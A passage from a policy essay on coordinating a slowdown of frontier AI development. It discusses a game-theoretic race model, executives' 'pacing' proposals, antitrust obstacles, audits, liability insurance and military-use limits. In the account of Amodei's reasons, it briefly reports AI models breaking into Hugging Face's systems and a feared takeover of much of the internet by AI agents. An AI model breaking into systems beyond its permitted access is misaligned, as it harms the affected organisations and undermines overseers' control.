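| One adopts the common-rule pace, two respond as they like | 0.06% and 35% | 57% |
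| All follow a common rule that may delay AI by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 47% |
| All follow a common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 6% |

When only one of the three developers holds back, its restraint achieves just 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. The other two slow down somewhat, but they still want to be first and can still cause a catastrophe.

Gan explains the difference by asking what would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. Under a common rule, the month is worthwhile if it cuts total risk (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to make up for the wait. A racing developer requires a cut of 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 points again make up for the wait, 0.5 points are needed because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 points make up for its worse chance of leading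 the market.

This is also why the White House Accord would not slow the race in Gan's model. The Accord provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each developer gains as much as before by going faster. To test how much more safety work would help by itself, Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The developers respond by putting all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe drops to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it drops to about 4%.

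A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large gain from safety work alone. Developers would also probably speed up less in response than the model predicts. In the model, they use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for research, which leaves none for customers. This is possible only because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the race.

Gan took two of the model's inputs, the racing speed and the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and sets the value of an early lead to produce that result. The model therefore cannot be used to predict how fast real developers would race. Surveys of AI researchers give much lower chances of catastrophe, with medians of 5% to 10%, though these estimates are not limited to a race of this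 kind. In the model, if the chance is 25%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%. Below about 12%, no value of an early lead makes the developers race as fast as Gan assumes.

Research could continue under a rule that left it only 0.06% of a developer's computing power. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so by the end of the modelled period that share would exceed everything the developer had at the start. The harder problem is political, because the rule would delay the most powerful AI by more than four years.

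The two models give different results for voluntary restraint mainly because the developers in Gan's model choose a speed once and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can match a rival's restraint and punish cheating by racing. Whether real developers could do the same depends largely on what they can see of each other's work.

### The calls for pacing

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that no company could step back alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped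 shape the wording, so the statement was not only a staff protest against employers.

On September 12, Amodei went further with a three-step plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever others did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government support.
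3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace: AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

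Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support for the plan, and Altman promised to let in evaluators too. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said no, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* objected for the opposite reason, calling the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

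In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. One of its five principles is a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period.

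The company made these real increases in safety investment without a common rule to protect it, but they are much smaller than what it wants the law to require. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days, and reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors apparently did not expect a six-week delay to make the company lose its position, although they may have been more pleased by the essay's description of how quickly Claude was helping Anthropic replace other companies' software.

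A legal speed limit would give developers less reason to cut safety to get ahead in the competition for government favour. Officials might still prefer the fastest supplier, but no developer could legally move faster than the limit. The limit would not protect usage restrictions. It would also need the support of an administration that has so far refused it, and it would not bind Chinese developers unless their government agreed to something similar.

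### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors, especially agreements to limit output. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) describes several ways developers could cooperate: testing one another's models, reporting accidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, or agreeing to pause when a model passes a danger threshold. A joint pause carries the most obvious legal risk because it directly restricts output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies from cooperating, even if they would win.

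Anthropic had raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause by June 2026. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September Amodei asked for a waiver that would let rival developers discuss joint limits on speed.

On September 18, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Courts normally want evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of one. Amodei's request for permission to hold talks also suggests that he did not think the companies already had a deal. But whatever its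 outcome, the lawsuit gives every developer a reason to say less about pacing.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' requested exemption a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Suspicion is reasonable because the common rule in Gan's model is the pace that maximises the developers' joint value, which is also what a cartel would choose. That pace is very safe in the model, but the model leaves out customers' losses from slower progress.

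A waiver would remove one reason developers cannot slow down together. It would also be a favour that officials could grant, narrow or withdraw, so companies that depended on it would have a new reason to avoid offending the administration, including on matters unrelated to slowing down.

Legislation avoids this problem because companies that obey a legal waiting period don't need an agreement with one another. Some supporters of pacing believe new legislation isn't needed. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to pace themselves, with little time to set up the system. Developers may also have more legal room to agree on safety tests than on speed. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which officials weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and standards work against any harm to competition.

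### Do common rules protect the largest companies?

The most common objection to all these rules is that they would help the companies that ask for them. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug maker that designs an approval process for generic drugs so costly that cheaper copies never reach the market. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could bear the burden. Some people who want regulation raise the same objection. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning it and does not want the industry to police itself.

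Amodei answered in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Fortune (2026). He again pointed to exemptions for small companies in state bills. His preferred form of pacing would hold back the very best models without restricting developers that are catching up, according to a copy of his post in The Code.

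This is a good answer for a small start-up, since the rules would not apply to it. It is also a fair one for a large developer in third or fourth place, which could catch up while the leaders waited. The leaders might still profit, because a joint slowdown would let all of them spend less on research.

The objection is strongest for open models. Users can change them, so a developer cannot maintain its safeguards after release, and a strict standard might effectively ban them. In Gan's model, openness can slow a race. If every developer published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all of them would choose the same pace as under a common rule. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish, so the result is a poor argument for relying on open models, though it is a reason to look carefully at rules that would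 remove them.

### Mandatory audits

Amodei had already called for mandatory tests and for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models. His November outline would also let authorities stop a developer from training such a model or using it internally. The government or outsiders it had approved would carry out the tests and audits, whereas under the Accord companies choose their own auditors.

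A required audit would make it harder for a developer to quietly cut its tests to meet an official's deadline. It could also give rivals the assurance that the companies Fudenberg and Koh describe need, provided that the auditor can see unreleased models and report on them. An audit of finished products alone would not reveal a secret head start.

An evaluator's independence depends heavily on who pays it. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives an evaluator a strong reason to please its client, as credit rating agencies had before 2008. The magazine also objects to METR's ties to people close to Anthropic's leaders, but METR's severe review of Anthropic in October suggests that those ties have not made it lenient. Regulators could reduce the conflict of interest by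 assigning auditors themselves and collecting the fees from all developers.

David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", Fortune reports, referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for slow bureaucracy. A slow regulator would be a serious problem in an industry that releases a new model every few months. Some people who fear AI worry instead that oversight would be too weak. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the safety standard to which Anthropic aspires "woefully inadequate", so an audit against it would not reassure people who share his view.

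The power to block a model could also make government favour more valuable. An official who disliked a company could delay its next release, which would hurt the company far more than losing a $200 million contract. Published thresholds, fixed deadlines and a quick appeal to a court would limit this danger.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm whether or not officials care about safety. A company that skipped a test to win a contract would bear some of the cost if the model hurt someone. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law, so that a developer could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness even if it obeyed every AI rule.

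In Gan's model, three companies compete to be first. If each counted all the danger its research poses to the three of them, instead of a third of it, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75% to 33%, even though they would still be competing.

Real liability falls short of this because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it can lose no more than the $100 billion it is worth. It will refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would remove the danger, although this would prevent $10 billion of expected harm.

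Insurance might close part of the gap. An insurer that had to cover $500 billion of the damage would charge at least $5 billion to take on that 1% risk, and could charge less if the developer took the precaution. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes other things insurers can do, such as inspecting a company, making it follow a safety code, or refusing to cover it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.

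Insurance can also make companies more careless, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. It reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Trout thinks this is most likely for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, since customers do little to discipline a company over those.

The developer in the example would not voluntarily buy $500 billion of cover, because it has only $100 billion to lose. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance by law, but only for catastrophic risks from a few major developers. The requirement should encourage these developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. A developer should not be able to meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owns.

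Competing insurers might offer low prices or easy inspections to win business, which a single insurer would not need to do. But a mutual insurer run by today's leading developers could charge a new rival too much, so it would itself need supervision. Sceptics such as the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz point to insurers that underpriced risks or encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. Insurance against AI catastrophes is also hard to price because there is no record of past claims.

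Liability would do little to help developers keep usage restrictions, because people harmed by a secret military operation may never learn which model the military used, let alone be able to sue its developer.

### Legal limits on military use

Congress could settle some of the disputes over military use by passing laws that apply to every supplier. If it prohibited mass analysis of commercial data about Americans, for example, "all lawful uses" would no longer include that practice. No developer could then win a contract by allowing it, and officials could not punish a developer for refusing.

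The limits in developers' existing government contracts differ widely. Google says it shares OpenAI's opposition to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* reports that OpenAI claims the final say over its model's safeguards, while Google promised to change its safeguards if officials asked.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, so that a human operator has at least a few seconds to consider an attack. Without that time, the group argues, the operator would approve whatever the machine proposed. Five seconds is very little time to judge whether a target is a civilian. It may also be too long for a ship defending itself against an incoming missile, so a law would need exceptions.

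In spring 2026, advocates hoped to put safeguards into the annual defence bill, but Congress was moving slowly. Defenders of the Pentagon's position think that existing law and the department's own policy already deal with the main dangers. If they are right, writing the same limits into law would add few new restrictions on the military, though the limits would be harder to change in an emergency. Enforcement is the larger difficulty, because the public cannot see how the military uses AI on classified networks, so Congress would have to give inspectors access.

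### Protecting a supplier who refuses

No law will anticipate every use a developer might object to, so Congress could also protect a company's other business when it turns down a contract term. Agencies could still buy elsewhere, but they could not exclude the company from unrelated work because it had refused. Before declaring a supplier a risk, officials would need evidence of sabotage or hostile control, and would have to consider milder measures and hear from the company. Judge Lin read similar protections into the law in Anthropic's case, but the appeals court did not, so Congress would probably have to amend the second statute.

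This would limit how much favour officials can withdraw. In the earlier example of two companies bidding for a contract, both considered dropping a safeguard they would otherwise have kept, because of the threat to any company that refused alone. A protected supplier would keep the safeguard whenever dropping it would hurt the company more than the contract would help. Officials could still tempt a company that would lose little by dropping its safeguard.

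The administration has a reasonable concern about such a rule, because the military must be able to keep a model it considers unreliable out of the weapons that contractors build. An exception for those weapons would address that concern without cutting the developer off from civilian agencies or private customers.

Agencies could also change what they reward. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to check AI systems thoroughly before awarding contracts for them, which would give careful developers an advantage. Agencies might also help by buying from several adequate suppliers instead of favouring whoever has the newest model. In Gan's model, halving the importance of an early lead reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, while doubling it raises the chance to 81%. Military contracts are too small to change the whole market that much, but Hegseth's demand for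 new models within 30 days of release makes being first more valuable.
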